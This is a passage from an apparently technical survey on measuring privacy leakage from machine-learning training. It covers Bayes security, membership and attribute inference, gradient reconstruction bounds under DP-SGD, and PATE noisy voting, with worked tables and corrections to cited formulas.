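| Adult | Age | 0.93 | 53% | 17% |
| Purchase | Membership | 0.87 | 57% | 23% |
| Purchase | One item | 0.99 | 51% | 11% |

The last column follows from β* by a rule explained below. (For Adult, the paper prints 20% and 16%, slightly less than its own β* values imply.)

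On Adult, a β* of about 0.9 corresponded to ε ≈ 0.5 with δ = 3.8 × 10^−6. For Purchase, δ was 4 × 10^−7. Cherubin and colleagues call a 55% success rate a relatively high risk for an ε that most people would consider extremely safe. But ε = 0.5 alone would permit 62%, so the directly calculated risk is lower. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that DP-SGD satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, and converting only one pair discards the information in the others. The tightest conversion uses the pair with ε = 0.

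The comparison also appears to mix two definitions of neighbouring datasets. The membership game replaces one record with another, for which a Gaussian approximation gives ε ≈ 1 with this much noise. It gives ε ≈ 0.5 only for adding or removing a record, in which case β* would be about 0.95 and the attacker would be right 52.5% of the time.

Attribute inference came out harder than membership inference on both datasets, but this depends on the data. No general bound for attributes can be better than the one for membership, because someone could design a model in which two ages produce gradients of full length in opposite directions. Cherubin and colleagues therefore measure how much the attribute matters during training. For each record in a batch, the program computes the clipped gradient for every possible value of the attribute and finds the largest distance between any two of them. If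 d_t is the largest such distance in the batch at step t, then

β* ≈ 1 − erf( p √(Σ_t d_t²) / (2√2 σR) ).

If every d_t were 2R, this formula would be the one for membership inference. In the Purchase dataset, changing one of a record's 600 items barely changes the gradient, so β* is close to 1.

This protection is less dependable than the membership figure. The distances depend on the weights at each step, so β* may differ between training runs on the same records, and the developer cannot know it in advance. Publishing β* could also help a membership attacker, because a single unusual record may determine the largest distance. Computing a gradient for every age from 17 to 90 is also slow, although an approximation based on the distance from the average gradient cut the time by a factor of ten.

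The 53% success rate for age applies to an attacker who has narrowed the age to two values. For k possible values, the Bayes capacity is at most 1 + (k − 1)(1 − β*), by the argument about pairs. With 74 equally likely ages and β* = 0.93, the capacity could be as high as 6.1, which would raise the chance of guessing the right age from 1.4% to 8.3%. A normalised advantage of seven points could therefore correspond to a sixfold improvement in the chance of guessing the age. The actual improvement is probably smaller, because most pairs of ages are harder to tell apart than the worst pair.

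### When few of the candidates are members

Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the hospital's training set, and runs the 60%/10% test on all of them. The test returns "member" for 60 members and 990 non-members. A "member" answer raises the probability that a person is in the training set from 1% to 5.7%, and a "non-member" answer lowers it to 0.4%.

The attacker's best guess is still "non-member" for everyone on the list. That guess is right 99% of the time with or without the test, so the min-entropy leakage and the normalised advantage are both zero. For this test, both measures are above zero only if the prior probability of membership is between 14% and 69%. Success rates without a baseline are even more misleading. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that if 10% of candidates are members, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 90%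 of the time without learning anything.

The worst-case values over all priors, 1.5 for the Bayes capacity and 0.5 for Bayes security, show a leak but do not measure its effect on the people on this list. The test multiplied the odds of membership by six for each person it flagged. An insurer that can investigate only 1,050 people would find 60 members among those flagged, compared with about 10 in a random selection.

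Pure differential privacy limits how much any output can change an attacker's probability that a record was in the training data, as explained in the section on noisy queries. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) applies this limit to an attacker with an explicit prior. With a 1% prior and ε = 1, no output can raise the probability above 2.7%.

Attackers can also use what they know about the population. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites et al., 2026) studies an attacker who sees the published averages of a private dataset and wants to know whether a particular person is in it. The usual tests treat a person's attributes as unrelated, so if half of the attributes are copies of one another, they count the same evidence many times. The paper's attacker uses a model of how the attributes depend on each other to calculate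 the odds of membership, and answers "member" if the odds are above a threshold. In simulations on five standard models of this kind, this attacker beat the usual tests. The work concerns published statistics, but someone attacking a trained model could know just as much about the population.

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) uses "prior" to describe how models behave, rather than how likely membership was to begin with, which the attacker still has to decide separately. A common attack trains many *shadow models*, some with the target record and some without, to learn how the model's confidence in that record varies in each case. With only a few shadow models, the estimate of this variation is unreliable, so Brännvall's test combines it with the average variation across all records. When the attacker had only shadow models trained without the target, this improved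 on the leading attack in 10 of 12 test settings.

### Rare answers that are almost certainly right

Now consider a test that returns "member" for only 1% of members, but for just 0.001% of non-members. The column maxima add up to 0.01 + 0.99999 = 1.00999, so its capacity is 0.014 bits. The two tests compare as follows:

| Measure | 60% and 10% | 1% and 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes capacity | 0.585 bits | 0.014 bits |
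| Bayes security β* | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Smallest possible ε | 1.79 | 6.91 |
| Chance of membership after a "member" answer, if 1% are members | 5.7% | 91% |

The second test is nearly harmless as measured by capacity and Bayes security, since an attacker who starts with even odds would be right only 50.5% of the time. But if the attacker ran it on a million members and a million non-members, it would correctly identify 10,000 members and wrongly flag ten non-members. The true positive rate is 1,000 times the false positive rate, so ε must be at least 6.9, and allowing a δ of 10^−5 barely changes this bound.

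Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should judge membership attacks by their true positives at a low false positive rate, because an attack can be accurate on average without identifying anyone confidently. Cherubin and colleagues show what β* implies for this score. If no more than half of the candidates are members,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1 − β*.

With β* = 0.99, an attacker who never mistakes a non-member for a member could still identify 1% of members. Bayes security therefore limits how many members an attacker can identify, but not how sure the attacker can be about each one.

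The trade-off curve from the previous section gives a tighter limit. For one setting of DP-SGD, with 50 epochs and σ = 2, Cherubin and colleagues compare the two:

| False positive rate | Most true positives according to β* | Most true positives according to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 1.2% |

The difference, which they describe as relatively small, is a factor of three at a false positive rate of 1%. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, β* would allow a true positive rate of 2.8%, while the single-Gaussian approximation gives a limit of about 0.0014%.

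Because DP-SGD's noise is Gaussian, the approximation determines the rest of the curve once β* is known. At a β* of 0.99, that curve does not permit anything like the 1%/0.001% test. An algorithm that occasionally publishes a record outright could have the same β* and would permit the test, so someone who knows only a system's β* cannot tell whether the test is possible. Ertan and van Dijk's formula has the same limitation, since it covers the attacker's accuracy but not the whole curve.

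### What a model reveals about a record and about everyone else

An attacker can use a model to guess a person's attribute correctly without learning anything from that person's record. Yeom and colleagues work through a simple case in which a linear model predicts the right dose of a drug. The attacker knows everything about a patient, including the actual dose, except a genetic marker with two equally likely values. The attacker tries both values in the model and keeps the one whose prediction is closer to the actual dose.

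Suppose the marker shifts the prediction by 2 units, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 unit for patients in the training set and 2 units for other patients. The attacker is then right 84% of the time for patients in the training set and 69% of the time for the others. The 15-point difference is the risk a patient adds by taking part in the study. The other 19 points above chance come from what the model reveals about patients in general. If the marker shifted the prediction by 20 units, the attacker would almost always be right for both groups, and taking part would add practically no risk.

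Yeom and colleagues define attribute advantage as the 15-point difference. An alternative they also describe compares the attacker with the best guess anyone could make without the model, and gives 34 points here. In their view, the first definition measures the risk from a patient's decision to join the study, and the alternative measures the risk from the researcher's decision to release the model.

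Under the first definition, anyone who can infer attributes can also infer membership. Given a complete record, the attacker hides the attribute, runs the attribute attack, and answers "member" if the attack recovers the right value. The membership advantage of this procedure equals the attribute advantage. An attacker with a membership test can also infer attributes by picking one of m possible values at random and checking whether the completed record is a member, but the resulting attribute advantage is only 1/m of the membership advantage. This agrees with Cherubin and colleagues, who found that attributes are harder to infer than membership.

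The choice of baseline has reversed the conclusion of at least one study. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues reported that a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin leaked patients' genetic markers. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, note that the attack was a 22% improvement over guesses based only on how common each marker was. It was only a 3% improvement over the same attack on patients outside the training set, which Fredrikson and colleagues had also run. Francis and Wagner conclude that the study was wrong about the privacy risk. They give the example of someone who guesses that construction workers are men and is right 98% of the time, which is not an attack even if data on construction workers has been released.

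*DeSIA* (2025) describes earlier work which found that popular attribute attacks often did no better than filling in the missing value from known correlations. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) distinguishes an ideal version of this baseline, in which the attacker has data that match the training set, from a practical version, in which the data differ from it. The paper argues that an attack which beats only the practical version still demonstrates leakage from the model. Such an attack does show that the attacker learned something new from the model, but what they learned may be a fact about the population. Only a comparison with people outside the training set can show that the model revealed something specific to its training records.

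Francis and Wagner add that averages can hide a few exposed people. Their measure, designed for anonymised tables, allows for an attacker who makes only the guesses that seem most likely to be right. In tests on moderately anonymised data, it rated more than a quarter of the attacks as a risk that an earlier method had rated as safe.

Whether min-entropy leakage includes facts about the population depends on the prior. Suppose an attacker knows that a genetic marker goes with one of two blood types in 90% of people, but not which one. A model trained on 100,000 records reveals which one. The attacker's chance of guessing the marker of someone whose blood type is known rises from 50% to 90%, a leakage of 0.85 bits. The leakage is the same for people whose records the hospital never had. If the attacker already knew which blood type the marker goes with, the chance would be 90% before and after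 seeing the model, and the leakage would be zero.

Differential privacy does not limit this kind of inference, as the majority vote over noisy labels showed. Bayes security, as Cherubin and colleagues use it, does not measure it either, because their attacker already knows all the other records and can work out the correlation from them. A β* of 0.99 for an attribute therefore means that including a person's record tells this attacker almost nothing more about that attribute. An attacker who knows less may still learn a great deal about the person from the model.

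### An attacker who sees only the final model

Few real attackers can watch a hospital train its model. Cherubin and colleagues tried to find a better bound for an attacker who sees only the final weights, but report that they failed. When a batch includes the target record, it changes the weights and therefore the later gradients of all the other records. An attacker who sees every step can account for this, so the proof for that case can ignore the other records. When the attacker sees only the final weights, the other records' later gradients may carry information about the target. Cherubin and colleagues tried to track the probability that the target has already influenced training, but it reaches 63% after one epoch and soon approaches 100%, so the resulting bound is trivial.

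Later results show that no general improvement is possible. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function (the error measure that training tries to reduce) for which the final weights leak as much as the weights from all the steps. Ertan and van Dijk show that, for some models, the final weights reach the exact worst case for their version of DP-SGD. A better bound for this attacker must therefore use some property of the model or its loss. Such bounds exist for convex problems, where training can't get stuck at a local minimum worse than the global one, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem. *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (2024) replaces a small network with a convex approximation and reports a balance between privacy and accuracy similar to that of DP-SGD on the original network.

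Ordinary networks may be much safer than the worst case. Ertan and van Dijk trained 150 pairs of image classifiers that differed only in whether the training data included a picture of a cat labelled as a deer. Their attack on the final models was right 51.3% of the time, below the exact limit of 53.9%. On average, adding the picture changed the attack's score by only 1/62 as much as the score varied between training runs. These results do not rule out a better attack. On a linear model designed so that the best attack is known, that attack was right 53.3% of the time, close to the predicted 53.9%.

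Attackers also rarely know every other record. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, consider an attacker who knows only that the training set is a random half of a known group, such as a hospital's patients. They analyse the *exponential mechanism*, which picks an answer from a fixed list and favours answers that fit the data well. At ε = 7.5, an attacker who knows all the other records could be right more than 99.9% of the time. For some groups of patients, an attacker who knows only the group is right at most 52.5% of the time, the same limit as for ε = 0.1. A hospital would lose this protection if the attacker obtained the other records.

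## Reconstruction of training images from noisy gradients

In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Suppose a group of hospitals does this with scans. A central server sends the current weights to each hospital, which computes the gradients for a batch of its own scans and returns only their average, so the scans never leave the hospital. The server receives an average from each hospital, uses these averages to update the weights, and sends out the new ones.

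Without noise, a gradient can reveal an image almost directly. In the first layer of a simple network, each weight connects one pixel to one neuron. The weight's gradient is the pixel's value times an error term shared by all of that neuron's weights. For a single image, the gradients of one neuron are therefore a scaled copy of the image. A batch mixes many such copies, so attackers search for the images instead. The *Inverting Gradients* attack (Geiping et al., 2020) starts from made-up images, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the pixels until their gradient points in nearly the same direction as the observed one.

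DP-SGD makes reconstruction harder by clipping the gradients and adding noise before the hospital sends them. Biswas, Dras and colleagues propose the Bayes capacity as the measure of the remaining risk in *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (2024). They develop the proposal further in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025).

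### A deterministic step and a noise step

The secret in this model is the batch the hospital chooses. Computing the clipped and averaged gradient from that batch is a deterministic step, C, and adding noise is a second step, D. The server sees one output of the combined channel C · D and has one guess at the exact batch. All possible batches are equally likely beforehand, so the leakage is the logarithm of the capacity of C · D.

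Biswas and colleagues show that the capacity calculation can omit the deterministic step, C. In C · D, the row for a batch is the row of D for that batch's gradient. Batches with the same gradient therefore have identical rows, and repeating a row does not change the largest entry in any column. As long as every input of D is the gradient of some batch, C · D and D have the same capacity. A developer can then calculate this capacity from the noise and the clipping alone, without analysing the network.

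### The capacity of Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise has a continuous range of outputs, so the sum of column maxima becomes an integral. If f(y | x) is the probability density of output y for input x,

capacity = ∫ sup_x f(y | x) dy,

where sup_x means the largest value over all inputs.

Take a single number x between −R and R, with added noise of standard deviation σ. If y lies between −R and R, the input most likely to produce it is y itself, and the density there is 1/(σ√(2π)). This interval has length 2R, so it contributes 2R/(σ√(2π)). If y is above R, the most likely input is R. The density falls off from there as half a bell curve, which has area 1/2. The outputs below −R contribute another 1/2, so

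capacity = 1 + 2R / (σ√(2π)).

For R = σ = 1 this is 1.80, or 0.85 bits.

A network with p weights has a gradient of p numbers, and DP-SGD limits its total length to R. The inputs then fill a p-dimensional ball, and the same argument gives

capacity = Z / (Γ(p/2) 2^(p/2) σ^p) + R^p / (Γ(p/2 + 1) 2^(p/2) σ^p),

Z = Σ_{i=0}^{p−1} C(p − 1, i) Γ((p − i)/2) (√2 σ)^(p−i) R^i,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C(p − 1, i) is a binomial coefficient. Both papers print the first term with an extra factor of 2. That cannot be right, because for R = 0 all inputs are the same and nothing can leak, yet the printed formula gives a capacity of 2. At p = 1 it gives 2 + 2R/(σ√(2π)). The mistake adds at most one bit.

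How the gradient is clipped matters much more. Biswas and colleagues use a network with 13,700 weights. If a developer clipped each coordinate separately to the range from −1 to 1 and added noise with σ = 1, the capacities of the coordinates, measured in bits, would add up to about 11,600. An image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 28 × 28 pixels of 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits. An image can't leak more bits than it has, so this bound would not rule out leaking the whole image.

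DP-SGD clips the length of the whole gradient. With gradients clipped to length 1 and noise of σ = 1, the capacity is about 168 bits. For an attacker who considers all 6,272-bit images equally likely, this could raise the chance of naming the right one from 2^−6272 to at most 2^−6104, which is still negligible. But an attacker who has narrowed the image down to a million candidates needs only about 20 bits to identify it, so the bound does not rule out identification with certainty.

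### Two kinds of noise on small images

To test the capacity as a measure of risk, Biswas and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with *von Mises–Fisher noise*, which changes only the direction of a gradient. The program scales the averaged gradient x to length 1 and replaces it with a random direction y, whose probability density is proportional to e^(κ x·y). A larger κ means less noise. The capacity is e^κ divided by the average of e^(κ x·y) over all directions y.

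They trained the network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, after reducing the images to 16 × 16 pixels. They matched the two kinds of noise at values of ε from 0.49 to 173 and ran the Inverting Gradients attack on batches of 128 images. The error is the mean squared difference between original and reconstructed pixels, so a larger error means better protection. The last two columns are recalculated here from the noise settings, with gradients clipped to length 1.

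| Noise | ε | Accuracy on MNIST | Error on MNIST | Capacity, ignoring batch size | Capacity for a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1.23 | 0.49 | 86.6% | 3.92 | 137 bits | 14,200 bits |
| Von Mises–Fisher, κ = 75 | 0.49 | 33.0% | 4.40 | 108 bits | 108 bits |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.204 | 112 | 91.6% | 2.89 | 819 bits | 43,400 bits |
| Von Mises–Fisher, κ = 400 | 112 | 75.4% | 4.34 | 569 bits | 569 bits |

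At the same ε, von Mises–Fisher noise gave a larger reconstruction error and a less accurate model than Gaussian noise. Raising ε made the attack much more successful against Gaussian noise but hardly changed its success against von Mises–Fisher noise. Biswas and colleagues conclude that ε is a poor guide for comparing kinds of noise. They found that similar capacities went with similar reconstruction errors, whichever noise they used.

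The ε values of the two methods assume different worst cases. For von Mises–Fisher noise, the calculation assumes that changing one record can reverse the direction of the batch's gradient. This can happen if the other gradients nearly cancel out, but it is not typical. For Gaussian noise, changing one record in a batch of 128 can move the average gradient by at most 2/128 of the clipping length. Von Mises–Fisher noise must therefore be far stronger to reach the same ε. At κ = 75, the cosine of the angle between the true and noisy gradients averages about 0.005, which means they are almost perpendicular. It is therefore unsurprising that neither the attacker nor the model learned much from the noisy gradients.

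The evidence for capacity is also weaker than the plots suggest. The formula for Gaussian noise treats the batch as a single record. In the algorithm, the hospital divides the noise by the batch size, while the average of 128 clipped gradients can still have length 1, so the capacity for the batch is much larger than the formula gives. Without the batch size, the ranking fails because von Mises–Fisher noise with κ = 400 has both a larger capacity and a larger error than Gaussian noise with σ = 1.23. With the batch size included, the ranking agrees with the errors, but the capacities of the two kinds of noise no longer overlap, so the experiment cannot show whether equal capacities lead to equal errors.

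On Fashion-MNIST with a smaller batch size of 16, Gaussian noise was slightly better than Von Mises–Fisher noise for both accuracy and resistance to reconstruction. Gaussian noise with σ = 1.23 gave an accuracy of 57.2% and a reconstruction error of 2.80, compared with 56.1% and 2.76 for Von Mises–Fisher noise with κ = 400.

The two scores for reconstructed images sometimes conflict. On MNIST, clipping without noise almost doubled the squared error, from 1.37 to 2.64. But it raised the structural similarity, a score closer to human judgement, from 0.235 to 0.258, which suggests a better reconstruction. The experiments cover two kinds of noise, one small network and tiny images, and nearly all the evidence comes from one attack. The older Deep Leakage from Gradients attack failed against even the weakest noise. These results are consistent with using capacity to compare kinds of noise, but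 they do not establish that capacity predicts reconstruction in general.

### When the noise step overstates the leakage

The channel model omits the randomness in the hospital's choice of batch. If the secret is one patient's scan, the server may not know whether the batch included it. Each row of the channel is then an average over possible batches. An average cannot exceed the largest value it covers, so the capacity of D is still an upper bound on the leakage, but the actual leakage may be lower.

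The model also covers only one gradient. If training uses a scan once in each of three epochs, the server receives three noisy gradients that depend on it, and the bound in bits triples. For an attacker who knows all the other records, only one clipped gradient is unknown, so even in a batch of 128 the bound at σ = 1.23 is 137 bits for one gradient and 411 bits for three epochs.

The possible gradients may fill only part of the ball. The images in the experiments have 256 pixels, so the gradients of a single image with a known label form at most a 256-dimensional surface inside a 13,700-dimensional ball. Restricting D to these gradients can only lower its capacity. If the surface were flat, noise perpendicular to it would be irrelevant, and the bound at σ = 1 would drop from 168 bits to about 23. Real gradient surfaces are curved, and nobody has calculated their capacity for a realistic network.

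Real images are also far from uniformly distributed. Biswas and colleagues assume that an attacker can eliminate unrealistic images but considers the rest equally likely. The bound holds without this assumption, because the capacity limits the attacker's improvement under any prior. But scans of the same organ from different patients look alike, so an attacker who wants only a close match may start with a much better chance than 2^−168. In that case, a capacity of 168 bits does not rule out an attack that always succeeds.

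The 2024 paper states that low capacity makes any attack less successful, whether success is measured by squared error or structural similarity. The Miracle Theorem supports this for non-negative gains, such as a reward of 1 for an image within a chosen error. It does not apply directly to squared error, which is a loss, or to structural similarity, which can be negative. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a lower capacity need not mean a larger squared error. Ranking two mechanisms for every attacker requires one to refine the other, which is rare when they use different kinds of noise.

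### Bounds that start with what the attacker knows

A bound on reconstruction can include the attacker's prior. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) assumes that the attacker knows every training record except one and has a prior for that one. An attack succeeds if its guess is within a chosen error of the true record. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy, no attack can succeed with probability above κe^ε, where κ is the best chance of success without the model.

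This success criterion is equivalent to a gain function that gives the attacker 1 for a close enough guess and 0 otherwise, so κ is the prior vulnerability. For exact guesses of a record with v possible values, the one-person limit on leakage from the section on noisy queries gives a slightly tighter bound, κ v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε). Balle and colleagues note that the two bounds converge as v grows.

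DP-SGD does not satisfy pure differential privacy, so they also prove a bound based on *Rényi differential privacy*, which limits an average of powers of the probability ratio instead of its largest value. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, then derived a tighter bound directly from the distributions of the noisy gradients. In terms of the trade-off function f from the section on randomised labels, it is

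chance of success ≤ 1 − f(κ).

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* proves this form for any mechanism with trade-off function f, and also for attribute inference and re-identification. The proof compares the real model with one trained without the target record. A guess based on the second model succeeds with probability at most κ, because that model contains no further information about the target. For each possible target, f limits how much more often the same guess can succeed with the real model. Since 1 − f is concave, averaging over the targets gives the bound.

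For one noisy gradient with σ = 1 that certainly includes the target, the bounds compare as follows when all candidates are equally likely:

| Number of candidates | Chance beforehand | Limit from Rényi privacy | Limit from the trade-off function | Limit from the capacity of 168 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 52% | 39% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.44% | 0.33% | 100% |

The second row could describe an attacker who wants the four digits of a licence plate in a photograph, an example from Hayes and colleagues. They argue that such a shortlist is often closer to the real privacy concern than a pixel-by-pixel copy.

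The capacity formula gives a loose limit here because it allows for every gradient in the ball, while a shortlist of ten images involves only ten rows of the channel. The 39% limit implies that a channel with those ten rows has a capacity of at most a factor of 3.9, or 1.96 bits. Even for a uniformly random 6,272-bit image, the trade-off function allows only 134 bits of leakage, compared with 168 from the capacity formula. For this network and noise level, the capacity formula gives the tighter limit only when the image has more than about 9,900 bits.

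Hayes and colleagues also built an attack that uses the shortlist. At each training step, it takes the inner product of each candidate's clipped gradient with the noisy gradient. It then sums these over all steps and picks the candidate with the highest total. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with ten candidates per target. Its success rate was close to their upper bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The earlier Rényi bound on the success rate was 100% at ε = 10 and 100. An attack this close to the limit would be a better test of capacity than the Inverting Gradients attack, which uses no shortlist.

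Biswas and colleagues claim that ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction, and results from Hayes and colleagues support this. Hayes's team varied the share of records in each batch and adjusted the noise to keep ε at 4 and δ at 10^−5 over 100 steps. When the share rose from 1% to 99%, the upper limit on the attack's success rate with ten candidates rose from about 20% to about 35%, and the actual success rate rose from 15% to 32%. The pair (4, 10^−5) describes only part of the trade-off function, and the two settings differ elsewhere on it.

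The estimated risk from an attacker can depend heavily on how it is calculated from the privacy guarantee. The released data from the 2020 US census satisfy differential privacy with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10^−10. According to *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, a standard conversion allows an attacker's chance of guessing an attribute to rise by more than 99 percentage points. The Rényi bound allows a rise of 73 points, and the trade-off function allows 52.

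For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the paper puts the largest possible rise in the attacker's chance of success below 0.001 percentage points, which contradicts its own worst case of 52 points. The permitted rise, 1 − f(κ) − κ, is concave in κ and never negative, so if it reaches 52 points anywhere, it must be at least 0.01 points at κ = 1/10,000. For Gaussian noise with the same worst case, the limit would be about one point, which would allow the attacker's chance to grow about a hundredfold.

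### Bounds on the error of a reconstructed image

*Fisher information* measures how strongly a small change in a record affects the probabilities of the possible models. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021) use it in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* to limit how accurately a record can be reconstructed, without assuming a prior over records. A reconstruction is *unbiased* if its average over the noise in training equals the true record, whatever that record is. If η² is the largest Fisher information in any direction, the variance of an unbiased reconstruction must be at least 1/η² in some direction.

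Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, extend this to DP-SGD. They also derive a simpler bound from Rényi privacy of order 2. For a number between 0 and M, the mean squared error of an unbiased attacker is at least

M² / [4(e^ε − 1)],

where ε is the Rényi parameter. For an age between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, this gives a typical error of about 20 years. For ε = 0.1 it gives 154 years, although anyone who always guesses 50 is wrong by at most 50 years. That guess is biased, so the bound does not cover it. Most attackers know something about ages or images, and using that knowledge makes their guesses biased.

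Guo and colleagues give a version for biased attackers, but it requires knowing how quickly the average guess changes with the true record. They tested only the unbiased versions of the two bounds. When they attacked a simple classifier trained with almost no noise, some reconstructions had smaller errors than the Fisher-information bound allowed, which they suggest is due to bias in the attack.

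Fisher information can be calculated for each record separately, so it can show differences between records that a single ε for the whole training set does not. In experiments with CIFAR-10, typical images of a class leaked least, and images that even people found hard to classify leaked most. However, the Fisher information values depend on the records, so publishing them could itself leak information.

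Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, give a lower bound on the average error of any attacker, biased or not. They combine an upper bound on the mutual information between a record and the training run with a lower bound on how unpredictable the images are. For a normally distributed number, an output that carries γ bits of mutual information can reduce the typical error to no less than 2^−γ times that of the best guess made without the output. For m independent such numbers of equal spread, the factor is 2^(−γ/m). Mutual information works well for average squared error, though it is a poor measure of the chance of one exact guess.

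One noisy gradient with σ = 1 carries at most 0.72 bits of mutual information about a record, yet it can have a min-entropy leakage of 168 bits. These figures are consistent because min-entropy leakage measures how much the gradient increases the chance of guessing the record in one try, and that chance starts almost at zero. The low mutual information implies that the image as a whole remains nearly as uncertain as before.

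Bourne and Allison trained a classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with ε = 16. It was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point less than without privacy. They guarantee that an attacker's typical pixel error is at least 51% of the error of the best guess made without access to the training run. At ε = 8, this guaranteed minimum is between 68% and 75% for four image collections. The developer can also measure error using the features a vision network extracts, which correspond better than pixels to what people notice. The guarantee is an average over the population, so it does not rule out an accurate copy of one unusual face.

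### Someone who sees only the deployed model

The deployed model's answers are a post-processing of the noisy gradients, so any limit on what the whole sequence of gradients reveals also limits what someone can learn by only querying the model. A capacity calculated for one gradient doesn't provide that limit. If the service returns only labels, the counting rule also applies, and the lower of the two limits holds.

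This person is also in a weaker position than the server, because the server adds the hospitals' contributions together. If 100 hospitals each add independent noise with σ = 1 and the server publishes only the sum, the noise in the sum has σ = 10, and the capacity for one scan in one round falls from 168 bits to about 17. The capacity does not fall for the server, because it sees each hospital's gradient separately.

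Returning a model's outputs instead of its weights may give little protection by itself. Balle and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a training image from a classifier's weights, using thousands of classifiers that differed only in that one image. They then replaced the weights with the classifier's *logits*, its raw scores for each class, on 200 MNIST images or 500 CIFAR-10 images. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, and were still much closer to the target image than the target's nearest neighbour in the dataset.

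The attacker knew all the other training records and the initial weights, and the training was otherwise deterministic. When the initial weights were secret, the attack on MNIST failed, even after the researchers trained five million classifiers to prepare it. It also failed against DP-SGD at values of ε usually considered too large to offer protection.

Hayes and colleagues found that at large ε, their attack on the gradients had errors orders of magnitude smaller than the attack on the final weights. The gradient attack began to work well on MNIST at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and on CIFAR-10 between 1,000 and 10,000. The failure of one attack against final models does not guarantee that others will fail, because for some models the final weights leak as much as the full sequence of gradients, as the previous section explained.

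## An ensemble that answers by noisy vote, and answers that are rare but revealing

A developer can also leave training unchanged and add noise to a model's answers. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) describes one such method, *Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (PATE). The developer divides the private records into separate parts and trains one classifier, a *teacher*, on each part. The teachers then vote on a diagnosis for each unlabeled public scan. A program adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the diagnosis with the highest noisy count. The developer trains a *student* on the public scans, using the released diagnoses as labels, and puts only the student into service.

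Each patient's record reaches just one teacher, as *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) points out, so it can change at most one vote. Without noise, that vote could still decide the result. If two diagnoses are tied for the lead among the other teachers, the winner shows how the remaining teacher voted. The teachers train without privacy protection, so a vote may depend heavily on a single record.

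### The leakage of one noisy vote

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage*, calculate how much a released label leaks about one record. Their attacker knows all the other records and exactly how each teacher trains, and the training is deterministic. Such an attacker can work out every vote except the one from the teacher that has the unknown record. To measure what remains, they use a conditional form of maximal leakage: the Bayes capacity of a table that keeps only the rows consistent with what the attacker already knows. This table has one row for each possible last vote. Diagnosis j is most likely to win when the last vote is for j, so

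leakage ≤ log Σ_j Pr(j wins | the last vote is for j).

The noise on each count follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^γ with each unit of distance from zero. A smaller γ means more noise. Adding a vote for j has the same effect as shifting the noise on j's count by one, which multiplies j's chance of winning by at most e^γ. Before the last vote, the diagnoses' chances of winning add up to 1, so the sum in the formula is at most e^γ. The leakage is therefore at most γ nats, or 1.44γ bits, however many diagnoses there are.

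Differential privacy compares two possible last votes with each other. Moving a vote from one diagnosis to another changes two counts, so a probability can change by a factor of e^(2γ), and ε is 2γ. Saeidian, Yavuzyılmaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication*, give the same value for publishing all the noisy counts, and releasing only the winner is post-processing of those counts. With γ = 0.1, and therefore ε = 0.2, the two analyses limit the leakage about one record as follows:

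| Analysis | Other teachers' votes | Largest leakage |
|---|---|---|
| From ε, any number of diagnoses | Any | 0.289 bits |
| From ε, four diagnoses | Any | 0.211 bits |
| From the vote, any number of diagnoses | Any | 0.144 bits |
| From the vote, four diagnoses | Any | 0.124 bits |
| From the vote, four diagnoses | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.123 bits |
| From the vote, four diagnoses | 90, 5, 5, 0 | 0.0015 bits |

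The last row shows the effect of agreement among the teachers. PATE's inventors had explained this effect intuitively. Saeidian and colleagues prove that concentrating the known votes on fewer diagnoses never raises the leakage when the noise is Laplace, Gaussian or any other kind whose density has a concave logarithm. The leakage is largest when the other teachers split evenly and smallest when they all agree, so more accurate teachers also give better privacy.

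The developer cannot simply publish the figure of 0.0015 bits, because it depends on the votes, which depend on the private records. A surprising label is also still informative. With votes of 90, 5, 5 and 0, a diagnosis with five votes is about 1.2 times as likely to win if the last teacher votes for it as if that teacher joins the majority. The leakage is tiny only because the majority's diagnosis loses less than 0.2% of the time.

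### Adding up over many answers

Training a student takes many labels. If C and D are the channels of two answers with independent noise, the capacity of both together is

Σ_y Σ_z max_x C_xy D_xz ≤ (Σ_y max_x C_xy) · (Σ_z max_x D_xz).

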